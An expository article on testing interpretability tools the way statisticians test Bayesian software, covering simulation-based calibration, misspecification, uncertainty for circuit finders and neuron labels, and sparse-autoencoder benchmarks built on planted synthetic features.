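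Stan's automatic diagnostics had also issued warnings in these cases, which would have alerted an attentive analyst to a problem. But those warnings don't show which way an estimate is off, or by how much. Neural networks that estimate posteriors have no comparable diagnostics. Säilynoja and colleagues trained such networks for two models of human decision-making, and both networks did well on data simulated from the prior. With real data, one had minor problems on one of two datasets, and the other was badly miscalibrated for one parameter on both datasets.

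The ordinary check can also be too strict. For a model of lynx and hare populations, simulations from the prior suggested a problem that disappeared once Säilynoja and colleagues conditioned on the historical records. Many of the populations simulated from the prior behaved nothing like real ones, and those were the ones that were hard to fit.

Posterior SBC still can't prove a program is correct. A program that always returns the prior passes it too if the parameters are the only test quantities, because its first and second posteriors both equal the prior. Säilynoja and colleagues included the joint likelihood among their test quantities.

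### When the simulator is wrong

Everything so far assumes that real data come from the same process as the simulated data. Suppose the noise in real measurements of μ has a standard deviation of 2, while the model assumes 1. The program correctly computes the posterior for its model, so simulation-based calibration gives uniform ranks however many simulations the tester runs. The program's 90 percent interval extends 1.16 to either side of its estimate, *y*/2. With real data, the error in that estimate is half the true value minus half the noise. This error has variance 1/4 + 4/4 = 1.25 and standard deviation 1.12, so the interval contains the true value only about 70 percent of the time.

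Statisticians call this misspecification. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) defines a simulator as misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) also applies the term to priors that give little weight to the parameter values that fit the data, and to observations unlike anything in the simulations. Neural networks trained on simulations are especially vulnerable to such observations, because they extrapolate poorly and can return biased or overconfident posteriors. Interpretability researchers face a version of this problem if a behaviour they plant doesn't resemble a natural one.

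A tester can measure how badly a suspected mismatch affects the analysis by building it into the check. For μ, this means simulating with a noise level of 2 and analysing with a noise level of 1. In 400 simulations, each outermost bin would hold about 60 ranks instead of 20. Because the tester introduced the mismatch on purpose, the uneven ranks indicate the size of its effect rather than a bug.

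Martin and Mortlock (2025) used the method this way in *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* to compare two programs that fit straight lines to astronomical data. One assumes normal distributions throughout, and the other models the scatter around the line with Student's *t*-distribution, which allows more extreme values. In one test, they simulated measurement errors from the Laplace and Cauchy distributions, which produce more outliers than a normal distribution and which neither program assumes. Across 400 simulations, the normal program gave biased estimates of the line's slope and intercept, while the *t* program recovered both without bias. Both programs gave biased estimates of the amount of scatter, but the *t* program's were less biased.

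That is good evidence for the *t* program when the errors have heavy tails, the case its designers had in mind. It provides little evidence about other mismatches, such as a curved relationship that both programs treat as a straight line. Martin and Mortlock acknowledge that their method won't fix a badly wrong regression formula.

Real cases with known answers would make a better test. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) compares several neural methods on a Gaussian problem with a misspecified simulator. With 1,000 calibration examples, every method except the one trained only on simulations produced nearly uniform ranks on held-out data. Such examples are hard to get, since analysts often use simulation because they don't know the true values for real data.

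### Comparing real data with simulated copies

Modrák and colleagues recommend combining simulation-based calibration with methods that can detect misspecification, such as posterior predictive checks. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst fits the model to the real data, draws parameter values from the posterior, and simulates a new dataset from each draw. If the real data have a feature that is very rare among the simulated datasets, such as a much larger maximum, the model probably doesn't fit.

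With one measurement of μ, this check barely works. The program predicts that a repeated measurement would have mean *y*/2 and variance 1.5, so the real *y* falls outside the 90 percent range of the copies only if it is above 4.03 or below −4.03. Even with noise twice as large as in the model, that happens only 7 percent of the time. Säilynoja and colleagues note that such checks use the data twice, once to fit the model and once to judge it, so the result can be too favourable.

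Twenty measurements of the same μ make the mismatch between real and simulated data obvious if the analyst compares standard deviations. The real measurements will have a standard deviation of around 2, while 95 percent of the simulated copies will have one between about 0.7 and 1.3. If the analyst compares averages instead, the real data will look consistent with the simulated copies, because the fitted posterior follows the average closely whatever the noise level.

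A mismatch between predicted and observed data also doesn't show how to correct the estimates. Suppose an analyst has one measurement each of many different quantities, and the measurements have variance 5 instead of the 2 that the model predicts. The noise might have variance 4 instead of 1, in which case the best estimate of each quantity is 0.2*y*, where *y* is its measurement. Or the quantities themselves might have variance 4 instead of the 1 that the prior assumes, in which case the best estimate is 0.8*y*. Both explanations predict the same distribution of measurements, so no predictive check on these data can distinguish them. Measuring some of the quantities repeatedly, or learning the true values of a few, would.

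## What corresponds to a prior, a dataset and an interval in interpretability

To test an interpretability tool the way statisticians test their software, a researcher needs a supply of true answers, data generated from each answer, and uncertainty estimates from the tool. Planting structure provides the answers and the data, but few tools produce uncertainty estimates.

### Matching the parts

Take a circuit finder, a program that searches a network for the connections responsible for a behaviour. The distribution from which the tester draws planted circuits plays the part of the prior. The tester might, for example, generate short programs at random from a fixed list of operations. The dataset is a network that runs one of these programs, together with the prompts on which the finder probes it. The finder's output stands where the posterior would be. The parts for a sparse autoencoder are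 similar:

| Simulation-based calibration | Circuit finder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Distribution over programs | Distribution over feature directions and how often each is on |
| Dataset | A network that runs the program, plus prompts | Activation vectors |
| Posterior | The circuit it returns | The dictionary it learns |
| Test quantity | For example, the number of connections in the circuit | For example, the number of features |
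| Interval | Usually none | Usually none |

The correspondence is only partial, because a Bayesian program uses the same prior that the tester draws the true values from, while a circuit finder takes no prior as input. Even if the finder reported confidence levels, they need not be right for the programs a particular tester happened to draw. Uneven ranks would therefore show only that the finder's confidence is wrong for those programs, whereas in Bayesian software they point to a bug.

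The uncertainty also has a different source. The grocer is unsure because the grocer has not seen most of the apples, whereas a tester can read every weight of a network and run it on as many prompts as the budget allows. The tester is still unsure which prompts represent the behaviour, and how far a fast approximation departs from the exact effect of a connection. A third problem is that preserving a behaviour does not single out one circuit, as *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) argues. More prompts help with the first problem but not with the third.

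### One answer and no stated confidence

The biggest gap is in the table's bottom row. A typical circuit finder returns one circuit, and a sparse autoencoder returns one dictionary. Neither usually comes with a stated confidence, so coverage is undefined. A tester could treat the single circuit as a set with one member and count how often it is exactly right. But if the circuit were exactly right in 12 networks out of 100, the tester would have no stated confidence to compare with that 12 percent, and so couldn't call the tool overconfident.

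Testers report recovery instead. Two common measures are recall, the share of the planted connections that the tool finds, and precision, the share of the connections it reports that are really planted. Precision depends heavily on how much the tester planted. Suppose a finder detects 90 percent of the real connections and wrongly reports 5 percent of the others:

| Possible connections | Real connections | Real ones found | False alarms | Precision |
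|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| 32,491 | 100 | 90 | about 1,620 | 5% |

The tool is equally good in all three rows, but a reported connection has about an even chance of being real in the top row, is very likely to be real in the middle one, and is almost certainly spurious in the bottom one. The share of candidate connections that are real acts as a prior. The test's design sets it, and a tester who publishes only the 89 percent doesn't report it.

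The bottom row uses a real network's size. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) counts 32,491 possible connections in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that many circuit studies use. The 100 real connections are an assumption, but published circuits are often small compared with the whole network. For the finder to reach 90 percent precision there with the same recall, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.03 percent. A test on small networks with densely planted circuits would give nearly the same results at both rates.

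Recall and the false-alarm rate can also change with the planted distribution, because some structures are harder to find. The same happens to coverage in ordinary statistics. *Confidence Sets and Hypothesis Testing in a Likelihood-Free Inference Setting* (2020) reports an experiment in which one method's 90 percent sets contained the truth 91.8 percent of the time overall, but clearly too rarely where the signal was weak and the background strong. Suppose a circuit finder's 95 percent sets contain the truth for 98 percent of short programs and 70 percent of long ones. If nine in ten planted programs are short, the overall coverage is 95 percent and the finder looks calibrated, but if only half are short, the coverage falls to 84 percent.

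### Intervals for the effect of an ablation

Some recent tools include uncertainty estimates. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) puts intervals around the scores that researchers get from ablations and similar experiments. The evaluator must first declare a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. The interval is for the average score over those two distributions.

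One test gives GPT-2 small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The evaluator then runs the model on an altered sentence that weakens the model's preference for "Mary", but copies in the activations of a few attention heads from the original run. The score is the fraction of the lost preference that the copied activations restore, from 0 to 1.

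For *n* tests fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that extends

√(log(2/δ) / 2*n*)

to either side of the observed average, where δ is the permitted chance of error. With 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, that is 0.03. But evaluators like to look at the results as they arrive and stop once these look convincing, which invalidates the interval. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which hold at every sample size at once. The simplest version spreads the 5 percent chance of error over all possible stopping points, and after 2,000 tests it extends 0.07 to either side.

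A better version uses betting. For each possible value *m* of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will fall above or below *m*. If *m* is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. The method discards every *m* whose gambler has reached 20 dollars, and the remaining values form a 95 percent interval. The interval is narrow when the scores vary little. In the GPT-2 experiment, it extended only about 0.005 to either side after 2,000 tests.

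Asiaee applied this to five circuits of between 3 and 13 attention heads. Their average scores ranged from 0.959 to 0.972, and the betting method needed between 102 and 118 tests per circuit to establish that its average score was at least 0.90. The circuit with 3 heads scored slightly higher than the one with 7. If there is only one true circuit, at most one of these sets of heads can be it, but all five intervals can still be right. An evaluator who reads "95 percent confidence" as confidence that a set of heads is the true circuit is mistaken, because the confidence applies to the interval for its average score.

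*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, uses the statistical term "estimand" for the quantity a method is meant to measure. It classifies a circuit ablation as evidence about the ablation's effect on the tested prompts, which is not enough to identify a unique mechanism. Asiaee makes the same distinction, writing that the method addresses the estimation of a declared quantity and leaves open whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

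Fidelity also depends on the declared interventions and is undefined without them. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits, then tested whether the smaller network still behaved like the original. In both networks, each test replaced some of the remaining units' activations with those from a run on a different image, then compared the predicted digits. The best of the smaller networks agreed with the original 99 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, and 69 percent of the time when the chance was 50 percent.

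Asiaee also checked coverage directly, using one fixed simplification of the digit network and taking its rate of disagreement over 100,000 tests as the true rate. Asiaee then repeated the evaluation 500 times, with up to 2,000 tests each time. When the evaluator checked the results after every ten tests and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value, the 90 percent betting intervals contained the true rate 93 percent of the time, compared with 99.6 percent without early stopping. The simpler intervals always contained it, so they were wider than necessary.

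This is good evidence that the intervals cover what they should. But all 500 runs concern the same pair of networks, the true value is an average score, and the experiment contains no planted circuit.

### Error bounds and sets of concepts for neurons

Other tools label individual neurons. From a list of candidate concepts, they choose the one whose presence in a collection of images best matches the neuron's activity. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives two kinds of guarantee for such labels.

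The more basic one limits how far the measured match can be from the match on all images of the same kind. If the measure is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the concept are both on or both off, then with probability 1 − δ the error is at most

√(log(2*C*/δ) / 2*n*)

for all *C* candidate concepts at once, where *n* is the number of images. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, every measured accuracy is within 2.3 percentage points of the true one. The winning concept is then at most 4.6 points worse than the best candidate on the list.

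Even an error bound that seems precise may be too wide to separate a good label from an empty one. In one of the simulations by Yan and colleagues, the neuron is on in 5 percent of images, the concept is present in 5 percent, and the two coincide in 3 percent, so the accuracy is 96 percent. A concept that never appears would score 95 percent, because the neuron is usually off. That one-point difference is smaller than the error bound.

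Another measure is more useful here, although its guarantee is looser. It divides the number of images in which the neuron and the concept are both on by the number in which at least one is on. The real concept scores 43 percent and the empty one scores 0. Only about 700 of the 10,000 images count, so the error bound grows to 8.7 points, but that is still easily small enough to tell the two concepts apart.

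Yan and colleagues checked the theory on synthetic neurons, for which they knew how well each of 1,000 candidate concepts matched. Over 1,000 repetitions, the gap between the chosen concept and the best one shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as predicted.

Their other guarantee concerns a set of concepts. The method, Bootstrap Explanation, resamples the original images with replacement and labels the neuron again using the new collection. After 100 repetitions, it adds labels to the set, most frequent first, until they account for at least 95 of the runs. If the right concept is missing from the set, at most five runs returned it, which would be extremely unlikely if each run independently had, say, a 90 percent chance of finding it.

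This comes closer to an interval for the correct answer, but it rests on strong assumptions. The right concept must be on the list, and it must match the neuron better than every other candidate by some margin. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and accuracy as the measure, the theory guarantees a 90 percent chance of success per run only if that margin is at least 4.5 points. In the simulated example, the real concept beat the empty one by 1 point. The proof also treats the runs as independent experiments, although all of them reuse the same images, so an unrepresentative collection could mislead most of them together. (The main text and the appendix even print conflicting versions of the final formula.)

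Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect lung opacity but responds to a hospital's markings on the image. If "hospital marking" is not on the list, all 100 runs might return "lung opacity". The set would then contain only that wrong concept, with no sign of uncertainty. Their simulations don't measure how often the sets contain a planted concept, though this would be easy to measure with synthetic neurons like theirs.

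### How much circuits change from sample to sample

Méloux and colleagues have done the most thorough study of uncertainty in circuits. They treat a circuit as a statistical estimate: a circuit-finding method averages each connection's effect on the output over a set of prompts, and a selection rule keeps the connections with large averages. Even when they computed the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a typical connection's effect across prompts was about half its mean. With a popular fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

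They then resampled the prompts 100 times, with replacement, and searched for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three language models and three tasks, which is what two circuits with 100 connections each would have if they shared 72. It ranged from 0.33, for a version of Llama choosing a later year than the one in the prompt, to 1.00, for GPT-2 small matching verbs to singular or plural nouns.

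The circuit finder's settings can matter more than the prompts. In the same Llama model and year task, changing two settings turned a circuit of 28 connections into one of 10, and the two circuits shared only 3 connections. Their answers differed from the full model's about equally often, on 19 and 20 percent of prompts. An interval that reflects only the choice of prompts would omit this variation.

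Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting such overlaps routinely, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. As future work, they propose that circuit finders return a posterior distribution over circuits, and they describe their resampled circuits as a first approximation of one. But a connection that appears in 80 percent of the resampled circuits doesn't necessarily have an 80 percent chance of belonging to the mechanism. Someone would first have to check on planted circuits whether about 80 percent of such connections are real, and the answer would depend on how many connections the tester planted.

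Part of the instability comes from the methods and can be reduced. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed how the approximation weights its measurements, which made circuits at least as stable under resampling and about equally faithful. Another part seems to come from the models. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in the noun and verb task, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups by sentence structure, with almost no overlap. If that is right, a single circuit for the whole task averages over two mechanisms, and a narrow interval around that average would not describe either mechanism.

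*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee of stability under small changes to the examples. The method runs any circuit finder on many random subsets of the examples, and the runs vote on each component. A component is included if the share of votes for it exceeds a threshold, excluded if the share against it does, and otherwise left undecided. If each subset omits 90 percent of the examples and the threshold is 95 percent, a decision to include or exclude a component will survive any five additions, deletions or replacements in the original examples, apart from a small chance of error in estimating the votes.

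In the experiments, the stable circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and often more accurate on unfamiliar images, which suggests that the unstable components were partly noise. But the guarantee applies to the finder's decision whether or not that decision is correct. A finder that ignores the network and always returns the same ten components would pass with no undecided components, much as a program that returns the prior passes simulation-based calibration. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead guarantees that a circuit stays faithful across a continuous range of inputs. This guarantee also concerns the circuit's behaviour, and several circuits could satisfy it.

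### A coverage check for a circuit finder

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a circuit finder's stated uncertainty covers planted circuits at the stated rate. Statisticians do run such tests for other hidden structures. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (2025), for example, simulates 10,000 datasets and counts how often a confidence set contains the true set of relevant variables. The following construction adapts the idea to circuits:

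1. Choose a distribution over programs and draw one. Its circuit is the planted answer.
2. Build a network that runs the program, by compiling it into weights or by training a network to follow it, as the makers of the InterpBench test collection did.
3. Run the finder on 200 resampled sets of prompts. Mark a connection "in" if nearly all the runs include it and "out" if nearly none do, and leave the rest open. The confidence set consists of every circuit that contains all the "in" connections and none of the "out" ones.
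4. Record whether the planted circuit belongs to this set, and how many connections are open.
5. Repeat with a new program each time, and compare the share of successes with the stated confidence.

For discrete structures, the natural way to build the set in step 3 from a posterior is to list the candidates from most to least probable and add them until their total probability reaches the required level, as *Asymptotic uncertainty quantification for communities in sparse planted bi-section models* (2018) describes. This works poorly with resampling because circuits have so many connections that 200 runs could return 200 different circuits, none of them the planted one. Another approach is to test every candidate against the data and keep those that aren't rejected. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes such confidence sets for the order in which variables cause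 each other. But 1,000 connections allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ circuits, far too many to test. Marking each connection as in, out or open avoids listing whole circuits, and the method of Anani and colleagues already produces output in this form.

The set contains the planted circuit only if every firm decision is right. A finder that makes 1,000 independent decisions, each with a 99.9 percent chance of being right, gets all of them right in only 37 percent of networks. The tester would therefore have to set thresholds for "nearly all" and "nearly none" so that the sets contain the planted circuit 95 percent of the time on one batch, and then measure coverage on a fresh batch.

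Coverage alone would again give a perfect score to a useless tool, here a finder that leaves every connection open, so step 4 also records the number of open connections. Ten open connections leave 1,024 possible circuits, which may still be informative if the finder firmly includes or excludes each of the other 990.

The number of networks limits how precisely the check can measure coverage. If the true coverage is 95 percent, the measured coverage has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/*N*) with *N* independent networks. That is about 5 percentage points for 17 networks, 2 for 100 and 1 for 475. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) reports an interval for the coverage. By the exact method used in that paper, a finder whose sets contained the planted circuit in all 17 networks could still have a true coverage as low as about 80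 percent.

Those networks must come from separately drawn programs. Running the finder on 100 sets of prompts for one network shows how well it does on that network, and running it on 100 networks trained to implement one program shows how well it does on that program, but the tester can't infer much from either about other programs. Long programs may be harder than short ones, so the tester should also report coverage separately for each, which requires more networks.

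A weaker check needs no planted circuit, so researchers could run it on ordinary language models today. *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023) points out that if two sets come from independent data and each has a 95 percent chance of containing the truth, they must overlap at least 0.95², or 90.25 percent, of the time. Two of the circuit sets above fail to overlap if and only if one marks a connection "in" and the other marks it "out". If more than about a tenth of pairs from independent batches of prompts contain such a contradiction, the finder's claimed 95 percent coverage is too high for that model. A finder that returns the same wrong circuit for every batch would still pass this check.

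## Features planted in synthetic activations

Planting features takes much less compute than planting circuits, because synthetic activations don't require a network and a program can produce hundreds of thousands of them a second. Designers of sparse autoencoders have long tested them on synthetic activations, but mostly with small datasets they made themselves, some with fewer than ten features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a large standard dataset whose features overlap, correlate and form hierarchies, as those of language models presumably do.

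### Building an activation

The generator starts with a dictionary of feature directions, each a random arrow of length 1. The standard setting has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension, so they can't all be at right angles. A short optimisation pushes them apart, and a typical feature then has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. (Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.)

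Next, the generator decides which features are on. Feature *i* has a firing probability *p*ᵢ, which ranges from 0.4 for the commonest features to 0.0005 for the rarest. For each activation, the generator draws one normal random number per feature and switches the feature on if its number exceeds the threshold

τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*ᵢ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the standard normal curve into the point below which that share lies. A feature that should fire 1 percent of the time gets a threshold of 2.33. Using normal numbers makes correlations easy to add, because the generator can draw correlated numbers without changing how often each feature fires. In the standard setting these correlations are mild, at about +0.05 or −0.05 for a typical pair of numbers, as calculated from the published settings. Two features that each fire 1 percent of the time and whose numbers have a correlation of +0.05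 fire together about 1.4 times as often as independent features would.

The hierarchy creates much stronger dependence. It places 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can be on only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one child of each parent can be on at a time. The generator raises the children's probabilities so that these rules don't make them rarer than intended. The other 5,504 features aren't in any tree.

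Each active feature then gets a strength from a normal distribution cut off at zero, with a mean of about 5 for common features and 4 for rare ones. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. The activation is the sum

*a* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *b*

where *c*ᵢ is the feature's strength (zero if it is off), *d*ᵢ is its direction and *b* is a small constant offset. On average 34 features are on, and the activation has a length of about 28, which matches a layer of the small language model Pythia-160m.

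These activations are hard to read even for someone who knows the planted directions. Because the directions overlap, readings along the direction of an inactive feature are not zero but vary with a standard deviation of about 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this interference superposition noise. Counting a feature as on whenever its reading exceeds 2.5 gives about 25 false alarms among the 4,096 most common features, roughly as many as are really on. Raising the threshold to 3.5 leaves about one false alarm but misses about 7 percent of the features with strength 5.

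### Two measures of recovery

The benchmark's standard autoencoder learns 4,096 directions, a quarter of the planted number, because language models presumably represent more features than any autoencoder has room for. Researchers call a learned direction, together with its strength on each input, a latent.

The matching score, MCC (mean correlation coefficient), compares the learned directions with the planted ones. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different planted feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and the score is the average over the pairs:

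MCC = (1/4,096) Σ |*w*ⱼ · *d*ᵢ|

Here *w*ⱼ is the direction of latent *j* and *d*ᵢ is the direction of its partner. A random dictionary would score about 0.15, because there are so many planted features that every direction is slightly similar to one of them. An MCC of 0.76 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees between partners. Only 4,096 pairs count, so an autoencoder can get a perfect score by recovering a quarter of the planted features.

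F1 measures whether the latents fire at the right times. The tester matches each latent to the planted feature with the most similar direction, then computes the latent's precision and recall as a detector of that feature. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is on in 100 samples, and its latent fires in 120, including 90 of those 100. Precision is 90/120 = 0.75, recall is 90/100 = 0.9 and F1 is 0.82. The benchmark reports the average over all latents.

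Both measures are necessary. If someone shuffled the learned directions so that every latent had another latent's direction, F1 would fall sharply, but MCC would not change because it ignores which latent a direction belongs to.

### What the autoencoders recovered

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder on 200 million activations each. The designs differ mainly in how they keep most latents off. The standard design penalises the latents' total strength, a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent, and BatchTopK keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of inputs. Matryoshka autoencoders use BatchTopK but also require the first 128 latents to reconstruct the activation without the rest, and likewise the first 512 and the first 2,048. This encourages the autoencoder to put general features first. The fifth design, matching pursuit, picks its latents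 one at a time.

The benchmark's documentation, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, lists the following averages over five training runs, with about 25 latents active for each activation. Variance explained measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, with 1 being perfect.

| Design | F1 | MCC | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
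| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a supervised probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, in this case activations labelled by whether the feature was on. The probes' average F1 was 0.974, so the activations contain enough information to identify nearly every firing, and one linear probe per feature can extract it. The best autoencoder scored lower, at 0.88, because autoencoders are trained without labels, which makes the task harder.

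Newer autoencoders have closed that gap. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how one of the benchmark's makers left Anthropic's Claude to work on the problem overnight. By morning Claude had raised the best F1 to 0.95, and within another day, with occasional human input, it matched the probes' 0.97. One of the improvements came from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning that the researcher had never heard of. The earlier 0.88 was therefore due to the designs people had tried, not a limit on what autoencoders can do with this data.

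MCC may be harder to improve. A comment under *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports an experiment that supplied the true strengths of the planted features and trained only the 4,096 directions. The MCC was still only about 0.87, probably because the autoencoder had too few directions to represent every feature separately and was trained to minimise reconstruction error. Suppose an autoencoder has room for a parent feature but not for its four children. Whenever the parent is on, exactly one child is also on, at the same strength, and each child appears equally often. The direction that minimises the squared error is then the parent's plus a quarter of each child's, which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the parent's direction. Learning this direction would therefore lower the autoencoder's MCC even though it minimises the error.

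The ranking of designs is also less settled than it appears in the table. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran four designs on SynthSAEBench with the settings from their own experiments. With 20 latents on, the average similarity between planted features and their closest latents was 0.64 for TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents per activation, and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the worst of the four. These results don't strictly conflict with those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test TopK, trained their autoencoders differently and computed slightly different scores. But they show that training settings can matter as much as design.

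Korznikov and colleagues' own planted test was harder. It had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 on at a time, so the interference was almost half as strong as a typical feature, compared with about a fifth in SynthSAEBench. They gave the autoencoders 3,200 latents, one for each feature, so lack of room can't explain the results. When all features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, every design explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other designs recovered between 7 and 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

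### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Matching pursuit explained the most variance in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments and had the lowest F1. Its procedure explains how both can happen. It finds the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, finds the best match for the remainder, and so on for 25 steps. If *r* is the remainder before a step and *w* is the chosen direction, the squared length of the next remainder is

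‖*r*‖² − (*w* · *r*)²

Every step therefore reduces the error unless the remainder is orthogonal to all the directions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents this steady improvement as an advantage over ordinary autoencoders, whose reconstructions stop improving as more latents activate. But the formula holds for any *w*, whether or not it is a planted feature.

Among thousands of directions, some will match the remainder fairly well by chance. By a rough calculation, 25 steps with 4,096 random directions would remove about a quarter of an activation's squared length in 768 dimensions, and about half in 256 dimensions, where random directions overlap more. A trained dictionary can remove more, because training adjusts the directions to exploit such overlaps.

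Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. As fewer dimensions made the features overlap more, matching pursuit explained more variance even though its MCC and F1 fell, while the other designs explained less. An ordinary encoder has less opportunity to overfit like this because it computes each latent's strength directly from the activation and can't fit what the other latents left over. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this is why researchers have struggled to beat such simple encoders. The experiment would have been impossible on a language model, where nobody can set the amount of overlap or check which features the autoencoder recovered.

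### Scoring the scores

For language models, researchers have to rely on proxy scores. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled the most widely used suite of them. A planted dictionary makes it possible to test such scores by computing them for autoencoders of known quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin did this for three of them:

- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier to detect a concept using only *k* latents. A high accuracy means that a few latents capture the concept.
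- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a probe for each of four related classes, such as professions. It then zeroes the *N* latents that matter most to one probe. The score is the accuracy which that probe loses minus the average loss of the other three.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a probe on biased data, for example with only male doctors and only women in other jobs, so that the probe may detect gender instead of profession. It then zeroes the *N* latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the damage this repairs.

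Chanin replaced the concepts with planted features. A sparse-probing task might test whether feature 1,347 is on, or whether features 17 and 1,098 both are. TPP used groups of four siblings from the hierarchy, and SCR used pairs of features from different trees. Some tasks served as negative controls. They used features outside the 4,096 most common, and the autoencoders presumably had no room to represent these rarer features, so there was no reason to expect even a good autoencoder to do well.

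The test covered 35 autoencoders, made from the same five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Chanin added three deliberately bad ones. Two had random weights, and one of these had a threshold that kept the usual number of latents on. The third was a trained autoencoder with shuffled directions. The test also included a "perfect oracle", whose directions were the 4,096 most common planted features and whose encoder returned their exact strengths.

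The table shows how well each score's ranking of the 35 trained autoencoders agreed with the ranking by MCC. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Proxy score | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, *k* = 16 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features, *k* = 16 | +0.87 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 (usual setting) | −0.03 |
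| TPP, *N* = 500 | +0.60 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 (usual setting) | +0.65 |
| SCR, *N* = 500 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked the truth reasonably well, but its scores level off near the maximum. On single features with *k* = 16, nearly every trained autoencoder had an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Researchers can use the score to identify a bad autoencoder, but can hardly use it to tell a mediocre one from a good one.

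TPP at its usual setting was unrelated to MCC, and its correlation with F1 was −0.69, so the autoencoders whose latents fired most accurately tended to get the worst TPP scores. TPP correlated more strongly with MCC on the negative controls (+0.42) than on features the autoencoders should have learned. SCR had a reasonable correlation at its usual setting, but the correlation changed sign when the score was computed by zeroing more latents.

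The shuffled directions exposed a fault in sparse probing that these correlations don't reveal. Sparse probing uses only the encoder, so damage to the directions doesn't affect its score. Chanin also shuffled the directions of a real autoencoder, trained on Google's Gemma 2 language model. Sparse-probing accuracy was 0.858 before and 0.857 after, and a score for how well people or models can describe the latents in words was 0.790 both times. TPP and SCR fell to about zero. Sparse probing probably tracks MCC among ordinary autoencoders because training tends to improve the encoder and the directions together. It would be useless for finding a design that improved one at the other's expense.

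### The oracle test

SCR at its usual setting scored the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. If an imperfect autoencoder can outscore the oracle, people who choose the highest-scoring autoencoder will sometimes reject the correct answer, and designers who optimise the score will move away from it.

One possible reason is that SCR zeroes a fixed number of latents, here ten. In the oracle, only one latent carries the unwanted feature, so SCR also zeroes nine others, some of which may carry information the probe needs. A worse autoencoder may spread the unwanted feature over several latents, in which case zeroing ten is about right. The same mechanism would explain why better autoencoders do worse when SCR zeroes 500 latents.

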